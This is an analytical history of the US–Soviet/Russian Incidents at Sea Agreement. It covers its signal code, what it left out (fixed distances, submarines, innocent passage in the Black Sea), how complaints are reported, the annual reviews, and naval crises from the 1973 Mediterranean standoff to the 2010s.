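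Moscow had more shipping at stake in such close encounters, but the protocol also protects some American ships that serve a military purpose. The US military charters commercial ships to carry its supplies, and these ships have no markings to show whom they are working for. The US Navy treats them as non-military, so Russian warships may not aim weapons at them, and the chartered ships' crews do not have to follow INCSEA's rules.

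### Lasers and radio jamming

The 2008 American list of prohibited acts includes two that were not in the 1972 agreement: using lasers in a way that injures people or damages equipment, and intentionally interfering with the other side's communications. The two governments had first adopted similar bans in a separate Dangerous Military Activities Agreement, which they signed in June 1989 and which entered into force on 1 January 1990 (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990). That agreement applies to all their armed forces when they operate near each other in peacetime, on land as well as at sea. Its ban on interference is narrower, covering only potentially harmful interference with command and control networks.

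The two bans probably became part of INCSEA itself in 1998. In November 1997 the Naval War College still listed them only under the 1989 agreement. Washington and Moscow amended INCSEA through diplomatic notes dated October 1997 and 28 May 1998. Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith's *Executive Agreements Database* gives the second date as the amendment's entry into force. The Navy's 2008 instruction cites only this amendment and the 1973 protocol, which concerned merchant ships, so the notes are the most likely source of the bans. The notes may also have changed the agreement's title and extended the searchlight rule to cockpits, since both changes appear in the same instruction.

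A later comparison, Raynova's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (2016), contradicts this. It states that the American, British and German agreements with Russia have no laser clause and that all the later ones do. But Raynova took the American provisions from the US–Soviet agreement and may have missed the 1998 amendment. The comparison also looks doubtful on Norway's 1990 agreement with Moscow, because High North News' *Norway and Russia Sign Updated Agreement on Security at Sea* describes a laser ban as new when the two countries updated that agreement decades later. The US Navy is the better authority on the current rules because it has to train its crews on them.

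A crew will usually notice a dangerous laser but may struggle to prove which ship it came from. Jamming is harder to prove, because radios also fail for technical reasons and the ban applies only to intentional interference. A crew that loses contact therefore needs evidence of both the source and the purpose of the interference.

### The special signals

Many of the rules work only if each captain knows what the other is about to do. Ships already had the International Code of Signals, which assigns meanings to combinations of letters and numbers so that crews can communicate without a common language. It was a general code for shipping, and its edition of the early 1930s had a section for medical messages (U.S. Coast Guard, 2020). In 1974 the two navies added a short code of their own for naval encounters.

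By 2008 the American table had just over fifty signals. Some are probably later additions, because the British–Russian protocol of 2021 introduces six signals that were already in it. Most consist of two letters and a number, and some take a second number for a distance, course, time or direction. These are some of the most useful:

| Signal | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| YV1 | The next signals come from the local code |
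| UY1, with a course | I am about to launch or recover aircraft on this course |
| UY3, with a direction | I am about to hold a gunnery exercise; please stay clear of the danger in this direction |
| UY10 | I am testing my guns |
| MH1 | Please do not cross ahead of me |
| RT9, with a distance | I shall cross astern at this distance, in hundreds of metres |
| RU2, with a time | I shall begin a turn to port in about this many minutes |
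| ZL1 | I have received and understood your signal |
| ZL2 | Do you understand? Please acknowledge |
| ZL3 | I have received your signal but have not understood it |

"RT9-6" therefore signals a crossing 600 metres astern, and "RU2-5" signals a turn to port in about five minutes. Officers can give exact distances in a signal even though the agreement prescribes none. If a captain announces 600 metres and then crosses at 100, the other side has specific grounds for a complaint.

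Crews can send the signals by flag, flashing light, radio or hand flags. Flags are extremely hard to read from the air, so the Navy has selected thirteen signals for voice radio between ships and aircraft. American ships may use the code while sailing with allies, unless it might confuse a third country's ships. Crews can also practise together, using one signal to propose a training exchange and another to end it.

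### A gunnery exercise, signal by signal

Suppose an American destroyer plans to fire its guns to the east while a Russian warship is shadowing it. The Americans should normally have broadcast a warning several days earlier. On the day, the destroyer hoists YV1 to show the Russians which table of signals to use, then UY3 followed by 2. UY3 means that the destroyer is about to fire, and 2 means east in the International Code's list of directions.

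If the Russian officers understand, they send ZL1. If they can read the flags but cannot understand them, they send ZL3, and the Americans have to try again. At night, or when the flags are hard to see, the destroyer should use a flashing light and back it up with radio. If the Russians don't answer, the Americans can send ZL2 to ask whether they have understood.

The destroyer would call "Russian warship" by radio on channel 16, the usual calling channel for ships, and identify itself as "U.S. warship". After contact it would send "Yankee Victor One" and then "Uniform Yankee Three tack Two", where "tack" separates the signal from the direction. The Russians would answer "Zulu Lima One". Either side may also use plain English if safety requires it. A U.S. Navy instruction gives a similar example with a Russian aircraft, but the American ship in it omits the "Yankee Victor One" that the instruction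 requires before every signal.

ZL1 confirms only that the Russians have understood. UY3 is a request, and a ship in international waters may decline it but must stay far enough away not to hinder the exercise. The Russian captain might stay to the east to watch the guns. The American captain may then complain that the Russian ship is in his way, but he may not fire towards it or aim at it, so he has to wait, move, or choose another direction and send UY3 again.

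## What the agreement leaves out

Moscow gave up its main demand, a rule on fixed minimum distances, to get INCSEA signed in May 1972. Washington refused rules for encounters between submarines and kept its freedom to watch the Soviet fleet. The agreement also does not cover territorial waters, where Soviet ships deliberately struck two American ones in 1988.

### Fixed distances

The Soviets wanted a rule setting fixed distances between the two sides' ships and aircraft, but got a committee instead. Under Article X, the committee was to consider "the practical workability of concrete fixed distances" for encounters at sea and in the air. As Raynova records, it had to meet within six months of the signing and make recommendations to the first annual review. That review led to the 1973 protocol on merchant ships but set no distances, and the two governments had still not agreed on any 45 years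 after the signing.

A captain can memorise a fixed distance, and his superiors can check whether he kept to it. That would have suited the Soviet navy, whose leaders apparently worried about their inexperienced officers. It would also have pushed American ships and planes back from the Soviet fleet. Lacy (1991), in *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building*, a RAND study for the Pentagon, argues that drawing lines in the oceans helps the weaker naval power more than the stronger one. He was discussing larger zones, but a fixed distance would create a similar but smaller zone around every ship.

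In both of Winkler's explanations for the American refusal, intelligence gathering and the law of the sea, a fixed distance would have limited where American forces could go. The US Navy's stated position, then and since, has been that captains and pilots should follow the rules of the road. There is also a practical argument for this. A zone around a ship moves with the ship, so a carrier that turned towards a trawler could put both in breach, and someone would have to decide which should withdraw. The rules of the road already settle that by requiring one ship to give way, and a separate distance rule might contradict them.

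Russian officials have raised the matter again in recent years. In 2016 Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, who chaired the Russian parliament's defence committee, complained to Interfax that INCSEA did not specify distances of approach or departure. In August 2017 Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, named INCSEA as an agreement the two countries could refresh. These were remarks to the press, but Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, thinks Washington may be missing a signal.

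Moss suggests that it may be time to set fixed distances, at least for aircraft. Radar, satellite positioning and computers make distances easy to measure, and modern cameras make breaches easier to document. Ships and planes also no longer need to come close to watch each other. He worries most about misread intentions. American commanders must defend their ships against a "demonstrated hostile intent", and it is hard to say when a fast pass at deck height shows such intent.

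Measuring distance was probably never the main obstacle, since warships already had radar in 1972. Moss's point about surveillance matters more, because a navy loses less surveillance under a distance rule if its sensors work from farther away. But the distances for aircraft would have to be large. In February 2017 a Russian Su-24 flew within 200 yards of the American destroyer Porter in the Black Sea at more than 500 knots. A plane at that speed covers a kilometre in under four seconds. A rule would have to keep the plane nearly eight kilometres away to give a crew half a minute to judge the pilot's intentions, and American patrol planes would have to stay just as far from Russian ships.

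In the close passes Moss lists from 2016 and 2017, though, the Russian pilots were the ones who flew too close. A fixed distance would have restrained them and protected American crews, so the US Navy may have more to gain from one than it did in 1971. Moss also sees obstacles to revising the agreement. Congress barred cooperation between the two militaries after Russia's intervention in Ukraine, and any new rule would have to fit the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea.

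### Submerged submarines

INCSEA barely covers what happens under water, although ships exercising with submarines must signal the submarines' presence. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes the lack of rules for encounters between submarines to American insistence. The likely reason is secrecy. A submarine following another depends on not being heard, so any duty to signal or keep a known distance would end its mission. American submarines were generally thought to be quieter, so Washington had more to lose from such rules.

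The risk outlasted the Cold War. On 11 February 1992 the American submarine Baton Rouge, on a covert mission, collided with the Russian submarine Kostroma in the Barents Sea north of Murmansk. Both were nuclear-powered. The Kostroma was surfacing and struck the Baton Rouge from below, near the stern. The collision damaged both boats but killed nobody. The Russians repaired theirs within months. The US Navy retired the Baton Rouge the following year, but the damage may not have been the only reason, since the boat was also due for an expensive refuelling.

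In most accounts, the Baton Rouge was trailing the Kostroma. The Russian arms control analyst Eugene Miasnikov thought it more likely that they met by chance. Both were using only passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, and breaking waves in the shallow water hid the noise of their engines. American submarines of the Baton Rouge's class also could not hear a boat directly behind them, and Russian submarines of the Kostroma's class had a similar blind spot.

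If Miasnikov is right, rules like those for surface ships would not have prevented the collision, because a captain cannot keep clear of a boat he does not know is there. Probably only a rule that kept American submarines out of the area would have worked. Russian officers wanted a similar rule for a different reason. In February 1993 Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who nominally commanded the former Soviet nuclear forces, revived an old Soviet call for zones closed to anti-submarine forces. He and Miasnikov feared that if American submarines could secretly follow Russian missile submarines, Moscow might be tempted to fire its missiles early in a crisis, before it lost them.

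Brooks, an American ambassador who had once commanded the submarine Whale, rejected such zones in 1993. He argued that no planner could count on finding even most of the Russian missile submarines. In a war, he reasoned, Russia would lose them one at a time over days or weeks, so its leaders would have time to think and would face no single moment when they had to use their missiles or lose them. He added that peacetime patrols like the Baton Rouge's made Washington less likely to misread Russian movements in a crisis. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a nuclear first strike, but it doesn't address the danger that a collision might sink a submarine, with its reactor and crew, close to a Russian naval base.

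Top officials in both governments took up the incident immediately and arranged a meeting between James Baker, the American secretary of state, and President Boris Yeltsin. The US Navy reportedly stopped some of its activities off Russian bases. But in March 1993 another American submarine, the Grayling, collided with a Russian missile submarine off the Kola Peninsula.

### Innocent passage in the Black Sea

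Washington and Moscow also disagreed about whether the Baton Rouge collision happened in international waters, as the Americans said, or inside Russia's territorial sea, as the Russians said. Similar disputes had already caused trouble between surface ships, and those were about the law as well as location.

Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through a state's territorial sea as long as they do not harm that state's peace, good order or security. The United States held that warships could use this right without asking permission. The Soviet Union required them to get permission, and in 1983 it issued rules that admitted them only on certain routes in the Baltic, the Sea of Okhotsk and the Sea of Japan, with none in the Black Sea.

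*Diplomacy at Sea* (Aceves, 1993) describes how the US Navy contested such restrictions by sailing through the waters they covered. American officials feared that other states would take the Navy's absence as consent. In the Black Sea, the Soviet response grew from protests to force. In February 1984, Soviet aircraft fired cannon rounds into the wake of the American destroyer David R. Ray, and a helicopter came within thirty feet of its deck. American officials called this a violation of the spirit of INCSEA.

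On 13 March 1986 the American cruiser Yorktown and destroyer Caron sailed into Soviet waters off the Crimea and came within six miles of the coast. A Soviet frigate told them they had violated Soviet territorial waters and asked them to leave. They acknowledged the message but stayed on course, and left after about two hours. Meanwhile, the Soviet command put its Black Sea air and naval forces on combat readiness. Admiral Vladimir Chernavin, who had succeeded Gorshkov as head of the Soviet navy, later suggested that the American ships might have been attacked if they had stayed longer. According to later Russian accounts, he also proposed to the Soviet leadership that year the milder method of bumping intruding ships.

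Moscow also accused the two ships of spying, and the charge was plausible. Pentagon officials admitted that the Caron carried extra electronic equipment on these voyages. Under the 1982 convention, passage is not innocent if a ship collects information that prejudices the coastal state's defence. Aceves thinks the ships probably gathered intelligence on the high seas, where it was legal, and may have stopped active collection once they entered Soviet territorial waters. But their radar and sonar would still have picked up Soviet activity.

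The same two ships came back on 12 February 1988. The Soviet frigate Bezzavetnyi warned the Caron by radio that Soviet ships had orders to stop violations, if necessary by striking the American ship with one of their own. The Caron replied that it was in innocent passage. At 10:02 a.m., about ten and a half nautical miles from the coast, a smaller Soviet frigate hit the Caron's port side and scraped its paint. A minute later the Bezzavetnyi, less than fifty feet alongside the Yorktown, turned into it. The impact tore away one of the Bezzavetnyi's anchors and damaged two missile canisters on the Yorktown's stern. The Bezzavetnyi threatened to do it again, but both American ships held their course and left Soviet waters before noon. Nobody was hurt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Bump 2 Navy Ships in Black Sea; U.S. Protests*.

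The CIA concluded that the Soviet leadership had almost certainly approved the collisions, perhaps expecting the collisions to look firm but measured. Soviet officers later recalled that nobody had thought of using weapons and that American sailors were on deck, waving and taking photographs. It seems to have been a fairly controlled use of force, although a frigate's bow scraped along a missile launcher.

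The Caron reported the collision as an "IncSea violation", but by Washington's own argument it was not one. Washington claimed innocent passage, which a ship can do only in a territorial sea, and INCSEA does not apply there. Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, told senators that the voyage had tested the right of passage, not the Soviet claim to those waters.

INCSEA's rules would have been awkward to apply off the Crimea even if the governments had extended them to coastal waters. On the high seas, each navy accepted the other's right to be present, so officers only had to agree on how to behave. The dispute off the Crimea was over whether the American ships could be there at all, and a duty to keep "well clear" could not resolve it.

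### The joint statement of 1989

Lawyers and diplomats settled the quarrel, which they traced partly to a difference between the official English and Russian texts of the 1982 convention. The English text of Article 22 lets a coastal state confine passing ships to sea lanes "where necessary having regard to the safety of navigation". The Russian text allows this in the event of necessity *and* with regard to safety, so Moscow could argue that security was a good enough reason.

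Baker and Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, signed a joint statement at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, on 23 September 1989. The attached interpretation of the law gives all ships, including warships, the right of innocent passage without prior notice or permission. A coastal state may prescribe sea lanes where safety requires them, but ships keep the right of passage where no lanes are prescribed. If the coastal state doubts that a passage is innocent, it must tell the ship why and give it a chance to explain or change its conduct. It may order a warship to leave only if the ship has broken the rules and ignored a request to comply. The two governments would settle disputes through diplomatic channels or other agreed means.

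Moscow thus conceded the legal point and changed its border regulations to match. Five days later the State Department told its embassies that the United States had no further reason or intention to send warships through Soviet territorial waters to assert the right. American warships could still pass through on ordinary voyages, but Aceves found no incursions in the Black Sea after the signing.

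Aceves credits the American voyages with forcing a resolution. The State Department likewise said that Moscow negotiated seriously only after the collisions of February 1988. But the governments' own account, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1989 USA-USSR Joint Statement on the Uniform Interpretation of Rules* (1989), dates "friendly and constructive discussions" from 1986. Relations were improving quickly under Mikhail Gorbachev anyway, so it is hard to know how much the voyages contributed.

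### Dangerous military activities on land and near the coast

Military officers were meanwhile working on a broader agreement. In 1987 Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested that the two militaries meet regularly to discuss dangerous encounters on land and in territorial waters, much as the navies already did for the high seas. According to the U.S. Navy, a joint working group met six times between October 1988 and May 1989 and used INCSEA as its model. Crowe and Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, signed the Dangerous Military Activities Agreement in Moscow, probably on 12 June 1989, the date the Navy gives, though Aceves gives 1 June.

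Besides its bans on dangerous lasers and on jamming command networks, the agreement covers accidental entry into the other side's territory. Troops or aircrews who stray across a border must try to contact the other side, which must tell them either to leave or to go to a place it names. There they can contact their own attaché or consul and get help with repairs so they can leave as soon as possible. Such a procedure would have been useful when General Scherrer's plane strayed into Soviet Armenia in 1970.

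The two sides may also designate "Special Caution Areas", where their forces must stay in communication and not dangerously hamper each other. They report incidents through defence attachés, as INCSEA does through naval attachés, and a Joint Military Commission takes the place of INCSEA's annual review.

After the Black Sea collisions, Carlucci had suggested principles for the talks such as "you don't ram ships", but ramming is not among the four activities in the agreement. A collision might count as hampering, but only inside a Special Caution Area that both sides had accepted. The agreement also did not change navigation rights, and an attached statement listed innocent passage by warships among them. Since the two governments still disagreed in June 1989 about what that right included, Aceves concludes that the agreement probably could not have applied to cases like the Yorktown's. INCSEA's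 method now applied near the coast, but the two governments did not address the most contentious coastal encounters until their joint statement in September.

### Fleets, weapons and exercises

INCSEA did not limit the size or weaponry of either fleet, and either navy could still follow the other if it did so safely. From 1986 the Soviet Union sought much broader restrictions. Lacy lists proposals to withdraw both navies from certain seas, keep forces a set distance from the other side's coasts, close foreign naval bases, and create sanctuaries where missile submarines would be safe from pursuit. In March 1989 Moscow proposed a smaller package at a 35-nation conference in Vienna. It would have required notice of large naval exercises, limited their size and frequency, banned them in busy shipping and fishing areas, and created a multilateral incidents agreement for the seas around Europe.

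The United States refused nearly all further limits on its navy. The head of its arms control agency said in October 1988 that it could accept no "additional constraints on its naval activities". He explained that it depended on the sea in a way the Soviet Union did not, because oceans separated it from its allies. President Reagan objected that navies operate worldwide and do not belong in a regional treaty, and that most countries could not verify limits on manoeuvres at sea. Soviet officers thought this unfair because their side was giving up its advantage in ground forces in Europe while NATO kept its advantage at sea.

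Lacy thinks both sides handled the matter badly. Moscow offered so many proposals, several of them plainly one-sided, that nobody could tell what it wanted, and the US Navy would not consider even minor measures. He divides ideas of this kind into "the manageable but marginal, and the unmanageable and unacceptable". He suggests that to win American acceptance, a proposal should deal directly with security, be simple to carry out and check, set no precedent for the law of the sea, and require no radical change in what navies do. INCSEA meets most of these conditions, though neither side can easily check compliance with its vaguer duties.

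### Whether the agreement was too narrow

That history supports the view that INCSEA was possible because it was narrow. Moss believes the Americans would not have signed an agreement that set fixed distances. Restrictions on submarines would have been at least as hard for them to accept. Even in the late 1980s, when relations were much better, the more ambitious Soviet proposals failed.

The two governments regulated the encounters that were easiest to regulate and left out some of the most dangerous. Collisions between submerged nuclear submarines and threats to strike warships near a hostile coast were at least as alarming as most of the harassment that INCSEA forbids. These omissions are a weak argument against signing in 1972, because a broader agreement does not seem to have been available.

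In the years after 1972, the two governments had an annual review, a committee and eventually much friendlier relations, and they filled some of the agreement's gaps. They protected merchant ships in 1973, and in 1989 they dealt with accidental border crossings and innocent passage. They did not agree on fixed distances or write rules for submerged submarines. The agreement also leaves out drones, because its definition of aircraft covers only crewed ones. The United States had little to lose from the changes it accepted, and on innocent passage it got almost everything it wanted. Fixed distances and submarine rules would have reduced its ability to watch and follow the other fleet, and it never agreed to give that up.

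## How the two navies handle a complaint

An American captain who believes that a Russian ship has broken INCSEA's rules reports the incident to his navy. Navy headquarters can then raise the case with the Russian naval attaché in Washington, and later with Russian admirals at the annual review. No third party hears the complaint, so it has an effect only if the Russian navy accepts it and changes what its crews do.

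The U.S. Navy set out its side of this procedure in its 2008 instruction to the fleet. The Navy replaced that instruction in 2021 with *United States and Russian Federation Incidents at Sea Including Dangerous Military Activities*, which keeps the fifteen-day deadline for detailed reports.

### From the bridge to the attaché

In a hypothetical case, the crew of an American destroyer in the Mediterranean sends a Russian frigate the signal MH1, which asks it not to cross ahead. The Russians reply ZL1, meaning that they understood, but then cut close across the destroyer's bow. The destroyer has to slow sharply, but the ships do not touch.

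The American captain first sends an urgent message in a format called OPREP-3. He normally uses the "Navy Blue" series, or the "Pinnacle" series if the incident is serious enough to interest the national leadership. The Navy wants him to send further messages as he learns more, without waiting for his crew to collect photographs and charts. These messages must contain enough detail for a useful conversation with the Russians, including the ships' positions, courses and speeds, the bearing and range between them, and the signals they exchanged.

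The fleet commander adds an initial evaluation of whether the frigate may have broken the letter or spirit of the agreement. The MH1 signal is only a request, so the Russians did not break the rules just by ignoring it. Since the agreement sets no minimum distance, the commander has to decide whether the two ships were too close for their speed.

The messages then go to the Chief of Naval Operations, the head of the US Navy. His staff may discuss the incident with the Russian naval attaché shortly after it happens, but they do not have to.

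The Navy tells its officers that these exchanges "are not diplomatic protests and should not be characterized as such". The US government has to make any protest through diplomatic channels, as it did after the Walker collisions in 1967. The 2021 instruction is also meant to keep the Navy's procedures separate from its dealings with the press and from State Department contacts. The likely reason is that a government has to defend itself against a formal protest, whereas an attaché can pass a question between naval staffs without anyone having to take a public position.

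In practice, a complaint between the two navies can differ little from a protest. In April 1980 the American landing ship Harlan County was watching Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The United States counted six breaches by Soviet ships and aircraft between 11 and 18 April, and US Navy officials took them to the Soviet naval attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin. Winkler, in his anniversary article for the Naval Historical Foundation, writes that they "protested". The complaint did not immediately stop the harassment, and two more incidents followed on 20 and 26 April. The two navies discussed the whole series in Moscow in mid-May.

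### Evidence that the other navy will accept

While headquarters talks to the attaché, the destroyer's crew prepares a detailed written report. The 2008 instruction sets the deadline inconsistently, at fifteen working days in one paragraph and fifteen days in another. The fleet commander adds a second evaluation as the report goes up the chain of command, and the report becomes the basis for discussion at the annual review.

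By then the Russian delegation will probably have its own ship's version of events. Based on what has worked in the past, the Navy therefore advises crews to write a chronology with times, positions and signals, noting whether each side acknowledged the other's. It also recommends recording a spoken narrative on a cassette to make an accurate chronology easier to build. For the destroyer, the most useful entry may be the time of the ZL1 reply, because with that on record the Russians can't claim they misunderstood.

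Crews should also reconstruct the ships' movements on a chart, starting early enough to answer the questions the Russians are likely to ask, such as whether the destroyer changed course first. A complicated encounter may need several charts.

The US Navy has found clear video to be "by far the most convincing evidence of a violation". Part of the American ship should be visible in the foreground, so viewers can judge how close the other ship was and how the two were moving. Showing the other ship's wake also helps, because a curved wake means the ship has just turned. A photograph of this kind could have been valuable after the Walker's second collision in 1967.

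Warships also take close-up pictures for intelligence, but the Navy considers these "of limited value" as evidence. A close-up may show every antenna on a frigate but not whether the ship was 100 metres or a kilometre away. The Navy still wants such pictures as a supplement and asks for images of the other ship's name or hull number. Crews should mark each picture with the time and the camera's location so that it can be matched to the chart.

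The report must explain any differences from the crew's earlier messages. A captain writing minutes after a near miss may well get a time or distance wrong, and the Russians may already have heard the wrong figure from their attaché. The Navy also tells crews not to classify the details of an incident as secret unless something about the operation requires it. This is sensible, since the Navy may want to show the evidence to Russian officers.

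### Complaints against American ships

When the Russians allege an American breach, US Navy headquarters forwards the complaint to the fleet commander, who obtains reports from the ships or aircraft involved and sends back a detailed evaluation. Headquarters then gives guidance if American crews may have broken the rules.

Each navy still investigates itself, as the British did after the Ark Royal collision in 1970, but under INCSEA the other navy can question the findings at a later meeting. Fleet commanders have to keep their records of an encounter until they receive the results of the review covering that period, so they may have to return to a case months later.

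### The annual review

Admirals lead the two delegations. In 1973 a vice admiral led the American delegation, and the first deputy chief of the main naval staff led the Soviet one. According to a Naval Historical Center photo caption, Vice Admiral William Crowe and the Soviet admiral Piotr Navoytsev attended the seventh review in May 1979, so Crowe had seen the system first-hand before he suggested similar meetings between the two militaries in 1987. A photograph released by the U.S. Navy (2021) shows Rear Admiral Shawn Duane signing a document in Moscow with the head of the Russian delegation.

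Diplomats also attend, but as advisers. Griffiths (2010) recounts in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* that one State Department adviser said he was "utterly amazed" by how frank and objective the officers were after a serious incident. Griffiths attributes this frankness to a professional culture that sailors share across national borders.

The two navies take turns hosting the reviews, and during the Cold War they usually met in late spring, alternating between Washington and Moscow. They have also met elsewhere, including Naples in June 2016 (Stars and Stripes, 2016) and Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017 (U.S. European Command, *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*, 2017). The next two reviews were in Moscow in July 2018 (U.S. Navy, *INCSEA 2018 Statement*, 2018) and in Washington in July 2019. The navies held none in 2020 because of the pandemic.

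The meetings also include social events. A senior Soviet admiral would give a dinner for the visiting Americans, and the American ambassador would hold a reception in return. In 1979 the Soviet delegation toured New York and Newport.

The discussions are private. Winkler recalls in a 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute that during the Cold War, the Navy staff in Washington had a stamp reading "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY" for papers it planned to discuss at the review. The Navy's recent announcements describe the subjects in general terms and give no findings. *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021), for example, mentions interceptions of "each other's aircraft" and encounters between ships, but no particular case.

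Winkler thinks this privacy is important because an admiral is unlikely to admit a mistake that the other side has already publicised. He notes that senior officers now often learn from social media that their own side has been accused of a breach. American officials have also discussed the review itself in public. In July 2016 Admiral John Richardson, then head of the US Navy, told reporters that the navy had used that year's meeting to complain about close passes by Russian aircraft. He did not say how the Russians had responded.

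The delegations can also discuss problems that the agreement does not cover. At the 1988 review, four months after Soviet ships deliberately struck the Yorktown and the Caron in the Black Sea, admirals from both navies discussed the collisions. Griffiths describes the conversation as remarkably open and says it produced recommendations that led to the political settlement a year later. He may be giving the admirals too much credit, since the governments traced their own talks on innocent passage back to 1986. But the officers could explain what had happened on the ships in more detail than diplomats could.

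Either side can use the review to ask for changes to the rules. Winkler writes in his paper for the Naval History and Heritage Command that the Soviets repeatedly proposed fixed distances at these reviews and the Americans always refused. Some American participants later told him privately that the proposal had probably been harmless and had addressed a real concern.

### The lost luggage of May 1973

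The first review opened in Washington on 14 May 1973. Vice Admiral J. P. "Blackie" Weinel, who led the American delegation, expected it to set the tone for later meetings. According to Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie*, his orders to the delegation began with "No posturing, no bragging, and no looking down our noses at the Russians."

Weinel also banned his officers from trying to gather intelligence, or even appearing to. He wanted them to listen as much as they talked and to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right. He said both sides could see that the games of chicken at sea were foolish and had to stop. He also told his delegation to be completely honest.

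The Soviet delegation flew to New York and changed planes for Washington, but its luggage missed the connection. The next morning Weinel went to the Washington Hilton to meet Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, who was still wearing the previous day's clothes and demanded to know where his luggage was. Weinel replied that the Americans had not finished searching it but should be done by about ten o'clock. This was untrue, and he later said he never understood why he said it.

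Alekseyev calmly ordered breakfast. For the rest of the visit he told people, "What an honest man Admiral Weinel is. I completely trust him!" He had presumably assumed the Americans would search his bags and was impressed that one of them admitted it. When Weinel landed in Moscow for the second review a year later, he noticed most of the Soviet reception party looking at their watches. His luggage arrived in a little over four minutes, and Alekseyev proudly told him he could collect it.

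Winkler credits the joke with creating the rapport that made the first review productive. But the story comes from Weinel, who had good reason to make it sound impressive, and his orders to the delegation probably mattered more. The review also led to the protocol protecting merchant ships, though the Soviets had good reasons to want that whatever they thought of Weinel.

### Admissions and changed practices

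Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s, heard a Soviet admiral admit that a Soviet pilot had violated the agreement and say that the pilot would be punished. Schoette called this "an unheard of event in the history of arms control dialogues". Neither government had admitted fault over the Walker collisions. Schoette's account is only one recollection and does not show whether the Soviets punished the pilot, but Winkler also found that Soviet delegations were generally willing to admit fault when their ships had broken the rules.

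At a news conference three weeks after the 1983 review, the American navy secretary, John Lehman, described how complaints had changed both navies' conduct. When a type of Soviet harassment began to look like a pattern, he said, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviets had complained about how American fighters joined up with Soviet bombers flying towards American exercises, and the US Navy changed its procedures after the two sides discussed it.

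Lehman's account of the American change is particularly believable, because a Reagan administration official had little to gain by announcing a concession to Moscow. He had more reason to exaggerate the Soviet changes, since he was defending the agreement as a success. Outsiders have no minutes to check either claim against. Officers can admit faults more easily because the meetings are private, but this also means that most evidence of the system's success comes from people who ran it, nearly all of them American.

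### No inspectors, arbitrators or penalties

INCSEA assigns nobody to inspect ships or verify reports. If the two navies still disagree after a review, they cannot refer the case to an arbitrator. The agreement also sets no penalty for a breach. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser to the US government, argued in 1980 that the annual review was the mechanism for seeking redress, but a delegation can obtain at most an explanation, an admission or a promise to change.

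The rules therefore depend on what the Japan Institute of International Affairs calls the self-control of ship commanders, and on their superiors' willingness to enforce it. The US Navy tries to prevent breaches by requiring headquarters to be as explicit as possible when a mission may bring American forces close to Russian ones. Fleet commanders have to issue guidance for such missions and insist on strict compliance. If a captain breaks the rules, his own navy has to discipline him, as before 1972.

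The main change is that an officer's superiors now have to answer for his conduct to another navy, often to people they have met before. Winkler notes that the Soviets kept the same delegates from year to year. An admiral who denied a breach that the Americans had on film could expect them to be less receptive to his own complaints, then and at later reviews. This gives both sides a reason to be fairly honest. The reason is weak if a government has ordered its ships to harass the other side, because an admiral who can correct a reckless pilot still cannot promise to stop something his political leaders want. In that case, Washington can still protest through diplomats or leave the agreement.

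### Incidents that nobody reported

The system also depends on crews reporting incidents, and American crews did not always do so. On 8 March 2022 Vice Admiral W. R. Merz, the deputy chief of naval operations for operations and plans, warned the whole Navy in a message that too few reports were reaching headquarters. He wrote that the incomplete picture "constrains our position" at the annual consultations.

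Part of the problem was that the U.S. Navy had two sets of criteria. Its units were already sending in "visual information" reports, with film or photographs, on many encounters with Russian ships and aircraft, and commanders used these to judge whether the other side's conduct was safe and professional. But the Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022) points out that an encounter can pass that test and still break INCSEA. For instance, a Russian pilot might keep a safe distance while pretending to attack. Some breaches, such as a simulated attack from beyond visual range, may not produce a visual report at all.

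Merz ordered the Navy's regional commands to check every visual report against INCSEA as well, and to state whether they thought a violation had occurred. If in doubt, they were to report the incident as a violation, and headquarters would evaluate it before the consultations. He also wanted to maintain "information balance", which may mean that he did not want the Russians to arrive with a longer list of complaints.

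Missing reports weaken individual complaints and also make it harder to notice when one kind of harassment is becoming a pattern. The success Lehman described depended on noticing such a pattern as it formed. Underreporting also makes it harder to measure how well the agreement works, because a fall in recorded incidents may mean only that crews are reporting less. Merz's order could instead produce many weak complaints, so much depends on how strictly headquarters screens them before presenting them to the Russians.

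## The agreement in crises from 1973 to 2026

The two navies kept holding INCSEA's annual review after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the shooting down of a Korean airliner and the Russian annexation of Crimea, though they sometimes held it late and with fewer dinners. They do not appear to have held a review since May 2021. Their conduct at sea was less consistent. Soviet crews apparently aimed weapons at American ships in October 1973, when the fleets came closer to fighting than at any other time since the signing. Russian pilots made very low passes over American ships in 2016 and 2017.

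### The Mediterranean in October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, less than seventeen months after Warner and Gorshkov signed the agreement. Moscow supplied the Arab states, Washington supplied Israel, and both sent more warships to the eastern Mediterranean. *A Tale of Two Fleets* (Goldstein and Zhukov 2004) reconstructs the standoff largely from Russian sources, including the journal of Captain Yevgenii Semenov, who served on the staff of the Soviet Mediterranean squadron. Most other accounts of how INCSEA worked in practice come from Americans.

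When the war began on 6 October, the United States had 48 warships in the Mediterranean and the Soviet squadron had 58 vessels. By 31 October the American force had grown to 60, including three attack carriers, and the Soviet squadron had peaked at 96. Those totals exaggerate the Soviet advantage, because only 57 of the 96 Soviet vessels were surface combatants or submarines. Missile numbers are a better guide to the danger. The Soviet squadron could fire 20 anti-ship missiles in its first salvo when the war began and 88 by the end of the month.

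The first salvo mattered because Soviet officers did not expect to survive an American air attack. They trained to fire everything they had before the carriers could launch their planes. "We are kamikazes," Semenov had written in January. The American carrier groups would have had to destroy the Soviet missile ships before those ships fired. Either side would have had a strong reason to shoot first if it had believed war was about to start. A crew that swung a missile launcher towards a carrier only to intimidate it could therefore have started the battle.

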